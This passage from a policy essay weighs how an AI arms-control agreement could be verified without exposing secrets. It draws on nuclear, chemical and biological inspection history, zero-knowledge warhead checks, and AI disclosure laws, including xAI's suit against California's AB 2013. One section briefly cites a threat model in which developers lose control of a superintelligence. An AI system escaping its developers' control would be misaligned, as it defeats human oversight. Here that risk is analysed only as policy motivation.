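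The two governments disagreed about other matters too, but Daley uses the two numbers to show that verification standards are partly political. Each number was a government's judgement, not a technical expert's, about how much doubt it should accept. Suppose a country has 50 ambiguous tremors a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Real inspectors would choose sites better than that, but seismologists could not have told the governments what chance of detection was enough.

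Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which treats "adequate" verification as a political judgement. Scientists can measure what an instrument will miss and how often it will raise a false alarm, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate. They can also exploit real uncertainty. Opponents of a test ban correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

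Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. If monitoring revealed no other secrets, they argue, both governments could accept whatever level of monitoring satisfied the most sceptical group in either country. Gallagher's point still affects their model, because the visibility a verifier demands may differ from the visibility needed to deter cheating. In the second version of the worked example, any level between 40 and 60 per cent would support a deal, but a legislature that insisted on 80 per cent would prevent one.

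An AI agreement would raise similar disputes about what size of undeclared training run the verifier must be able to detect, how quickly, and how reliably. Daley expects some critics to find real defects and others to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

### How fear of spying feeds doubt

Daley's central claim is that these problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying restricts the data it supplies, which leaves the verifier less sure that the country is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the verifier's country use this doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting it requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. In the first version of the worked example, opponents might raise the visibility needed from 60 to 70 per cent while the prover cut its safe limit from 40 to 30, which would double the gap from 20 points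 to 40.

Progress in AI could speed up this cycle. Better analysis helps a verifier detect violations, but it also lets the verifier infer more from the same records. More efficient training methods may let a run below the compute threshold produce a system the threshold was meant to prevent. Critics would then have good reason to ask for more than compute totals.

According to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, better satellites make agreements easier, because they can collect the same pictures with or without a treaty. A better sensor inside a facility, however, may make agreement harder unless the prover can confirm what the sensor records. The verifier may have to reveal details of its own equipment to make that possible.

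Daley explains how the cycle could work but gives no example of it happening in full. In the INF negotiations, the opposite happened. Once the United States considered what Soviet inspectors could see on American soil, it asked for less access, and the narrower proposal succeeded. Any AI agreement that gave both sides the same inspection rights would similarly discourage excessive demands, though it would do less to restrain a country that believed it had little worth stealing.

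Daley proposes that experts from both sides test what a monitoring system detects and what it leaks before governments settle on their positions. Scientists did comparable work on detecting nuclear tests, and negotiators later used it in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, which Daley thinks is far too slow for AI.

### Could the stakes justify the exposure?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about an agreement not to develop artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all mental work. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. But they expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work, and they note that no economy can depend on a system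 that has not been built yet. States could further limit what inspections reveal by keeping the clusters that train such systems separate from the computers that run military AI.

Separation would protect military secrets and could raise a prover's safe limit considerably. It would also cost money, since a state could no longer move chips freely between the two kinds of work. It would do little to protect the developer's algorithmic secrets, because the developer uses them in the training cluster. A very large cluster doesn't reveal its owner's aim, since companies also use such clusters to train commercial models. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computation.

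Katzke and Futerman also argue that states would accept some loss of secrecy because a race would be so dangerous. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should expect its rivals to consider attacking its AI project before it succeeds. If the project did succeed, its developers might lose control of the system, or a few people might use it to take over the country. Katzke and Futerman therefore think each state would rather hold back, provided its rival does too.

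In one illustration, each state receives 10 units if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than one chance in nine that its rival will do the same. Even poor verification might provide that much confidence. But if racing alone were worth 9 units instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure. If it were worth more than 10, as a confident leader might believe, the state would have no reason to hold back, however good the monitoring.

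Under the inequality from Coe and Vaynman's model, higher stakes can either lower or raise the visibility the verifier needs. In the first version of the worked example, the prover valued the deal at 50 units and the verifier needed 60 per cent visibility. If fear of a race doubled the value of the deal to 100 units, the verifier would need only about 24 per cent. But if the value of winning doubled as well, from 370 to 740 units, the verifier would need about 66 per cent.

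Katzke and Futerman give an example of a US government that would race despite the danger. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Monitoring that lowered the second figure below 10 per cent would reverse that choice, even if some doubt remained about what China was doing.

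## How did earlier inspection regimes handle military and commercial secrets?

Governments and scientists have tried several ways to keep inspectors from learning more than they need to check compliance. In Iraq, the United Nations relied largely on the neutrality of its inspectors. Negotiators included protections for companies in a draft agreement on biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover sensitive equipment. Physicists have also designed a test for nuclear warheads that never records the secret information.

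### Iraq: banned weapons and the president's bodyguards

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify that Iraq had done so and was not starting again. Almost any laboratory, factory or large building could have held something relevant, so the inspectors needed access to almost everything.

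In Iraq, the secret most at risk was how Saddam Hussein stayed alive and in power. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, point out that Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. Iraq's Special Security Office both protected him and concealed the weapons programmes, so inspectors had to visit its premises and question its staff. The United States was covertly helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and it could have passed them anything it learned about his guards.

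UNSCOM also watched more than 300 arms plants and research sites with cameras. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM, with Iraq's consent, began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. In The Washington Post, Gellman (1999) reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, and these messages had little to do with banned weapons.

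They did know about a different eavesdropping operation, which intercepted the radio messages that Iraq's security services used to hide things from inspectors. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that American officials confirmed they had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request. They gave UNSCOM the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Press reports said that information from the operation helped the United States choose targets within the regime for its December 1998 air strikes. The officials responded by blaming Iraq for having the same institutions guard both the weapons and the regime.

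The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from unnamed officials and classified documents. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when it installed the relays, did not believe the story. He said Iraqi counterintelligence agents took the stations apart all the time and would have noticed anything that did not belong. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had withheld information from UNSCOM (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). If Gellman's sources were right, a host can open a monitoring device repeatedly and still miss what is inside.

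Those sources also said that American officials had considered the danger of discrediting international inspections but went ahead because they thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely. Coe and Vaynman note that a third-party monitor could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state was complying. That works only if both sides trust the monitor to keep everything else secret. UNSCOM depended on governments for experts and equipment, and the United States, which supplied much of its technology, was also trying to overthrow the Iraqi government.

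#### Did the spying end Iraq's cooperation?

Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and the remaining monitoring on 31 October. Detailed press reports about spying appeared in January and March 1999, so they cannot have caused the bans, although Iraq had been accusing UNSCOM of espionage for years. Coe and Vaynman offer better evidence of Iraq's motives. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites such as palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office.

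The reports made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Its chairman, Richard Butler, had already announced that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended monitoring that would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before (Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). It also recommended that the UN use its own employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. This might have reduced deliberate spying, but even honest inspectors would still have had to enter sensitive places, such as the rooms where Saddam slept.

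After the invasion of 2003, American investigators concluded that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials had taken Iraq's refusals to cooperate with inspectors as evidence of a hidden arsenal. Coe and Vaynman report that the intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption in believing that the programmes continued, because they expected Iraq to hide the evidence well. An internal CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, blamed analysts for not examining Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

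Analysts who suspected Iraq of hiding weapons had some excuse, because it had concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected and exposed it. Iraq also had reasons besides fear of spying to hold back. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), its leaders expected sanctions to continue whatever they did, because denial kept them in place and each new admission made their removal less likely. The leaders also had serious trouble controlling their subordinates. Coe and Vaynman think that without the threat to the regime, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. Braut-Hegghammer's account makes that doubtful, since inspectors who protected every security secret could still have found old violations that prolonged the sanctions.

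### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows work on vaccines and other defences. It has no formal verification system, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. By 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Toth, had written a 218-page compromise text. Under this text, members would declare certain facilities, accept visits to some of them, and face an investigation if another member suspected a violation.

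Inspectors under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have had to judge a state's intentions, because the convention's central ban depends on whether work has a peaceful or an offensive purpose, and the same equipment can serve either. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His reasons, printed in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), concerned both secrecy and the likelihood that inspections would find anything.

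Mahley said that ordinary-looking details of a drug plant can be trade secrets. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of the market its owner expects and the likely profit, and the arrangement of its equipment may be what makes production efficient. The draft allowed hosts to protect such information, but he expected companies to need the protections so often that they would seem to be hiding something. A competitor or hostile government could then make a false accusation, which the company could answer only by giving up the secret. Even with the protections, an inspector might infer the secret from what was left in view.

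Mahley also doubted that the visits would catch violators. The United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and they changed often. Suppose a country has 10,000 such sites, declares 500 and receives 25 visits a year. If a secret weapons project were equally likely to be at any site, inspectors would have a 0.25 per cent chance of visiting it in a given year, and they might not recognise it when they did. A country that was cheating would also keep the project away from its declared sites. Mahley said that his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete information.

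If that was correct, no amount of access would have been enough, so secrecy was not the deciding obstacle. Supporters of the protocol had a lower standard. They wanted declarations and visits to make a government less confident that it could hide a violation, even if inspectors would often miss one. According to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), the Clinton administration accepted roughly this argument in the 1990s. The administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but thought more openness could deter some cheating.

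#### Secret work on defence

Mahley's other secrecy objection concerned biodefence, the work of protecting soldiers and civilians against biological attack. The United States had the largest such programme of any country in the talks, and so the most to lose from declaring it. Rules that covered all biodefence work would expose what American scientists knew about weaknesses in the country's defences, but exempting sensitive work would let a country that was cheating hide its violations.

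Six weeks later, in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001) revealed that the United States had been secretly copying the main steps an enemy would take to build a biological arsenal. The Defense Department had used commercially available parts to build a plant in Nevada that could produce biological agents, though the department said the plant had made only harmless substitutes. The department also planned to make a modified strain of anthrax to test the American vaccine. The CIA had reportedly built a model of a Soviet biological bomb, without a fuse, and tested it.

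When reporters asked whether keeping these projects confidential had influenced the rejection, Pentagon spokesperson Victoria Clarke answered "Absolutely not." She then said the protocol's main problem was that it would make biodefence very hard (Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). Both statements could be true, because the government had objected to exposing biodefence work since negotiations began. The timing is therefore little evidence that these particular projects influenced the decision.

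The projects show why protecting the secret while checking the claim would have been so hard. An inspector who came across the Nevada plant would have had to learn its purpose, which was classified. The White House considered the work fully legal, but Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called that reading of the convention a "gross misrepresentation". A European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to describe questionable work as defence.

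#### Would it have failed anyway?

Ward argues that the talks would have reached an impasse even without the American decision. Russia wanted the protocol to list agents and set permitted quantities, which he thinks would have created legal "safe harbors" for weapons work. Russia also initially proposed that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise investigations. A group led by Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to weaken export controls on biological equipment. Under its proposal, a country that refused a sale might have had to show an expert panel its intelligence about the buyer. Some developing countries also wanted to replace arms-control visits with visits that offered technical help.

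Ward infers Russia's motives from its proposals and from suspicions about its weapons programme, not from Russian records. But the negotiators needed consensus, and these disputes were unresolved when the United States withdrew its support. The 2001 failure is therefore good evidence that a powerful state can refuse inspections to protect commercial and military secrets, but weaker evidence that better safeguards for those secrets would have produced an agreement. In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to discuss compliance and verification again, among other subjects.

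### Chemical plants and covered equipment

The government that rejected the biological protocol on grounds of business secrecy had already accepted international inspections of its chemical industry. Mahley explained the difference in the same speech. The chemicals used to make weapons also have commercial uses, but for economic reasons only a limited number of plants make them. Because these chemicals are toxic and corrosive, the plants need recognisable equipment. A government can therefore list the plants, inspectors can visit them regularly, and an unlisted plant of this kind is suspicious in itself.

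The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists according to their risk and commercial use. Companies report what they make or use. On routine visits, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) mainly check that a plant's activities match its report and that it is not making the most dangerous chemicals. They can often do this without learning the details that make a product profitable, such as the temperature or catalyst used at a particular step.

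The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidential information. The OPCW, which administers the treaty, may request only the minimum it needs, must classify what it receives, and must restrict each document to staff who need it. Its employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Most of these rules protect information that inspectors have already collected, whereas managed access limits what they see.

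#### How managed access works

Under managed access, a host may hide particular things but must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. When another state's suspicion prompts an inspection, the treaty allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host may also ask inspectors to analyse samples only for the presence or absence of listed chemicals, so that the results do not reveal the rest of a recipe. It may ask them to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all.

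Random selection lets the host keep most rooms closed but not choose which ones. It is more likely to expose a large violation than a small one. Suppose a site has 20 similar storerooms and the inspectors may open five picked at random. If the host has hidden banned equipment in one of them, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If the host has spread the equipment over four, they have about a 72 per cent chance of finding at least some.

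Routine inspections have given companies and inspectors long experience with confidentiality, but companies rarely face an inspector who suspects them of making weapons. When such suspicions arise, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

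No member of the OPCW had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members had instead asked for missions with improvised mandates in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections, but in May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named the airports or other points of entry that inspectors should use, and 107 had not supplied information about radio frequencies.

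States have had opportunities to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2018, a gas bomb killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) begins its discussion of using the procedure with that attack. But a state that requests an inspection takes risks. It has to name a site, which may reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will say that they have proved its innocence. Ward saw both dangers in the proposed rules on biological exports, under which a state that blocked a sale would have had to reveal its intelligence or lose the dispute.

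Nobody therefore knows how managed access would work when the accuser is hostile and the host has real military secrets, which is the case that matters most for an AI agreement. The host might cover everything important that inspectors came to see, or the alternative evidence it provides might reveal more than it expected. The right to demand an inspection may have deterred some violations without being used, but the absence of requests is equally consistent with governments believing that the procedure's drawbacks were too great.

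### Can inspectors recognise a nuclear warhead without seeing it?

Most nuclear arms treaties have limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors can count from outside. A treaty that required states to dismantle individual warheads would need a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy, or a state could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. But a warhead's design is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because it could help others build a bomb or defend against one.

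The INF Treaty raised a simpler version of the problem, because the banned SS-20, which carried three warheads, and the permitted SS-25, which carried one, looked similar inside their launch canisters. The plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, which pass through the canister wall, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. At Soviet missile bases, American inspectors could measure neutrons at points along a canister and compare the pattern with what they expected from an SS-25. The inspectors needed only to tell one warhead from three, so the measurement revealed very little about how the warheads worked.

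#### Information barriers

Inspectors need much more detailed measurements to confirm that a single object is a genuine warhead, and these would reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that makes the measurements and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as a green light for a warhead and a red light for anything else. The secret data still exist inside the device while it works, so the host has to be sure that it contains no hidden memory or transmitter. Iraq's experience with the camera relays suggests that this concern is reasonable. The inspectors also have to be sure that the host has not rigged the device to show green for any object it chooses.

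Each side could examine the device before use, but the last side to handle it might alter it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, who propose an alternative in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, warn that information barriers make inspection systems significantly more complex. This makes the systems harder for both sides to check and may reduce their confidence in the agreement as a whole.

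#### The zero-knowledge protocol

The alternative is to avoid measuring the secret at all. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. According to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), whose paper is about applying the idea to warheads, the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced it in the 1980s for digital information. In the warhead version, the inspected state has to prove that a test object matches a reference object, which both sides already accept as a genuine warhead of the same type. Inspectors might, for instance, pick the reference from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with dummies.

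*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, Nature, 2014) describes a version in which a machine fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. Dense or thick parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. These detectors need no electronics, which removes one place to hide a transmitter, and the bubbles stay until somebody counts them.

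Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with bubbles that form the negative of the expected picture. Suppose each detector should finish with 1,000 counts. The host preloads 360 counts where a genuine warhead would let 640 neutrons register, and 750 where it would let only 250 register. The inspectors see only the totals, which for a genuine warhead are 1,000 at both points.

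| Detector | Count from genuine warhead | Host's preload | Total for genuine warhead | Count from dummy | Total for dummy with the same preload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 640 | 360 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,060 |
| B | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,150 |
| C | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead produces a count of 1,000 at every detector. Inspectors can predict that result before the test, so they learn nothing about the design from it. They can identify the dummy in the table because it lets too many neutrons through at detectors A and B.

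The host could try to cheat by preloading the dummy's negative instead, which would be 300 at A, 600 at B and 100 at C. To deter this, the inspectors randomly choose which preloaded array goes with which object. If the host has prepared one array for the genuine reference and another for the dummy, and the inspectors swap them, the reference shows 940 at A and the dummy shows 1,060. A cheating host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in a single round, and a one in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent, over five rounds. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspectors' confidence as 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth. The random choice doesn't affect an honest host, because its two arrays follow the same pattern.

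#### What the noise reveals and hides

Real totals will vary around 1,000 because neutrons arrive at random. A count that averages 1,000 will typically be off by about 32, the square root of 1,000. If the host preloaded exactly 360 bubbles every time, only the other 640 counts would vary, typically by about 25. At detector B, where only 250 counts came from the beam, the total would typically vary by about 16. Inspectors who repeated the test often enough could use the amount of variation to reconstruct the picture of the warhead.

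The host therefore has to let the preload vary randomly in the same way, around an average of 360 or 750. The sum of two such counts behaves exactly like a single random count with an average of 1,000. Its typical error is then 32 at every detector, whatever is in front of it, so the scatter reveals nothing either.

Noise also makes small differences harder to detect. The dummy's reading of 1,060 at detector A is less than two typical errors above 1,000, so a genuine warhead would occasionally produce it by chance. The reading of 1,150 at B is almost five typical errors too high, which would hardly ever happen by chance. Inspectors can improve the test by combining many detectors or running the beam longer. If every count were five times as high, the dummy would read 5,300 at A, compared with an expected 5,000 for a genuine warhead. The typical error would be only about 71, so the difference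 of 300 would be more than four typical errors. Glaser and Goldston used a maximum of 5,000 counts in their simulations. The calculations in the Nature paper indicated that the method could reliably detect when somebody had removed material from a warhead.

The protection works only if the host's objects match. If they differ, the readings show where and by how much. An honest host that placed its warhead slightly askew could expose part of the warhead's outline, so the two sides would have to agree very carefully on positioning.

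In 2016 Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, tested the idea physically. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reported that they sent neutrons through steel and aluminium cubes in different arrangements and showed that they could compare the objects without revealing sensitive information about them. The experiment established that preloaded detectors work outside a computer simulation, but it did not involve a warhead, a rival government or a host with something to hide. A year earlier, APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* had described relatively little progress since the Nature paper, and little need for it. No treaty then required inspectors to authenticate individual warheads.

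### What made some secrets easier to protect

Secrets were safest when inspectors had a narrow question about an object they could point to.

| Arrangement | What inspectors had to establish | Did they know what to examine? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | No banned weapons or programmes anywhere | No | Reported spying, obstruction and an Iraqi ban on inspections |
| Biological protocol | No offensive purpose behind biological work | Only for declared or suspected sites | Never adopted |
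| Routine chemical inspections | A plant's activities match its declaration | Yes | In use since 1997 |
| Chemical challenge inspections | A suspected site is not breaking the treaty | One named site | No request by July 2025 |
| INF neutron measurement | A canister holds one warhead, not three | Yes | Used under the treaty |
| Zero-knowledge protocol | Two objects match | Yes | Tested on metal cubes |

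Politics explains part of this pattern. Both superpowers wanted the INF Treaty by 1987, whereas Iraq accepted inspectors after losing a war, and one of the governments helping the inspectors wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power. A neutron detector would not have prevented UNSCOM's collapse under those conditions. But distrust does more damage when the claim being verified is broad, because inspectors are then entitled to enter places full of unrelated secrets, and the host has to guess which secrets they came for.

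Verifying only a narrow claim also leaves much unchecked. The INF measurement could not detect an SS-20 in an uninspected forest, and the zero-knowledge protocol cannot find an undeclared warhead. Negotiators accepted this limit for missiles partly because a useful missile force needs bases, vehicles and crews, which satellites and other inspections might find.

An AI agreement would contain both sorts of claim. A finished model is a fixed set of numbers, so two parties could at least define what it means for one copy to match another. Inspectors can also point to a sealed rack of chips. But the claim that no undeclared training run exceeded the limit covers every data centre in the country, including any that the government has not admitted to owning, so it is closer to the claim that UNSCOM had to check.

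## How much do AI disclosure laws let developers withhold?

No treaty requires AI developers to admit inspectors, but several laws already require them to report on their models. Legislators have faced the same problem as arms negotiators, since an honest developer may have good reasons to keep some of this information private. They have mostly asked for summaries, and some laws let developers redact sensitive passages or send certain information only to officials.

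### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduce that danger and protect unreleased weights. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their tests for catastrophic risk and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to hire outside evaluators, or disclose how much computation they used or how they trained the model.

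A developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available for others to use, and giving it to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months without publishing a report on it. Meanwhile, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company would have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risks from internal use. Only staff with a specific need may read these summaries, and the state's public-records law doesn't apply to them. The summaries come close to confidential capability reporting, although a company can describe a danger without giving the measurements behind it.

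Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 might not require the company to report the theft.

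SB 53 lets a developer redact from the documents it publishes whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years, but it doesn't have to send that original to any official. The state's attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

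That reason might come from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on safety incidents for telling the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and some of those staff will have read the unredacted documents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it. A developer with a secret worth far more might accept that risk, although it could face several penalties and damage its reputation.

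SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. It therefore does not cover most of the military and intelligence uses that would matter most to a foreign rival.

### New York, the European Union and training data

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

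The EU AI Act requires developers to disclose more to regulators than to the public. Companies that supply general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of computation used, and give it to the EU's AI Office if asked. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most powerful models send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

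California has a separate law on training data, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems available to Californians, whatever the developer's size. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" on 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, whether the developer bought them and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. Systems built only for national security and supplied only to federal bodies are exempt.

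| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers publish? | Safety framework; summaries of risk tests at release | Summary of training content; some summaries of safety documents | Summary of training data |
| What goes only to officials? | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Technical documentation on request; full safety reports; incident reports | Nothing |
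| What may developers leave out of the public version? | Trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that other laws protect | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | No stated right to redact |
| Who sees the full version? | Nobody outside the company automatically | The AI Office, for safety reports | Nobody outside the company automatically |
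| Are purely internal models covered? | Yes, mainly through confidential summaries | Usually not | No |

### xAI's case against AB 2013

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The next day it published a short summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more.

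In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked the court to block AB 2013 while the case continued. The company argued that developers spend heavily on finding good data that their competitors aren't using, because it lets a model answer in ways that other models can't. It said customers care mainly about how well a model performs, while a rival has the skill and the motive to act on a description of the data. xAI therefore argued that the law took its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. It also argued that the law forced it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow.

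xAI cited its confidentiality terms for employees and its limits on who could open the files, and for how long, as evidence that it had treated the information as secret. It also cited court orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that classed training data as "Attorneys' Eyes Only", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. Those orders support xAI's claim that the data is sensitive, but they also show that courts can use secret data without publishing it.

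California replied that AB 2013 calls for factual information about a product, which helps people compare AI systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from. It said that xAI had not identified any trade secret that a high-level summary would reveal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the law in *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026). It argued that courts should apply a more relaxed First Amendment test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

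#### The March ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his order in detail. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and so had the right to sue, and that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had written mostly about the industry in general and conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data. It had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

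The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. A law that makes a company speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. But Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it informs people choosing between products, so he applied a less demanding test. He was not persuaded that information about training data is useless to all consumers, but he lacked the evidence to say whether a narrower rule could have achieved California's aim. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which falls short of the likelihood an injunction requires. On vagueness, he observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

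His ruling on trade secrets is awkward for companies, because a company must describe a secret fairly exactly to prove that the state is taking it. A state that sought compensation from a rival for revealing an AI capability would have the same problem, but with no neutral judge to read the description privately.

#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the district court paused its own proceedings. In a September filing the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals which data to collect. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. They seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's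 lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it while the main case continues.

OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries of their training data without suing. OpenAI groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, partners' data, information from users and synthetic data, and says that collection began around 2018. A competitor would gain almost nothing from this. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI would find it much harder to claim a loss if the attorney general accepted summaries this general. The public would also learn little from such summaries.

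The property claim is strongest for older models. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, and a company that collected data before the law existed can say it expected to keep the details private. Sokhansanj also notes that a similar claim against SB 53 is weaker because that law gives developers a right to redact. The free-speech claim could affect more laws, because some of xAI's arguments would also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and ordinary financial and environmental disclosure rules.

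### What can outsiders check?

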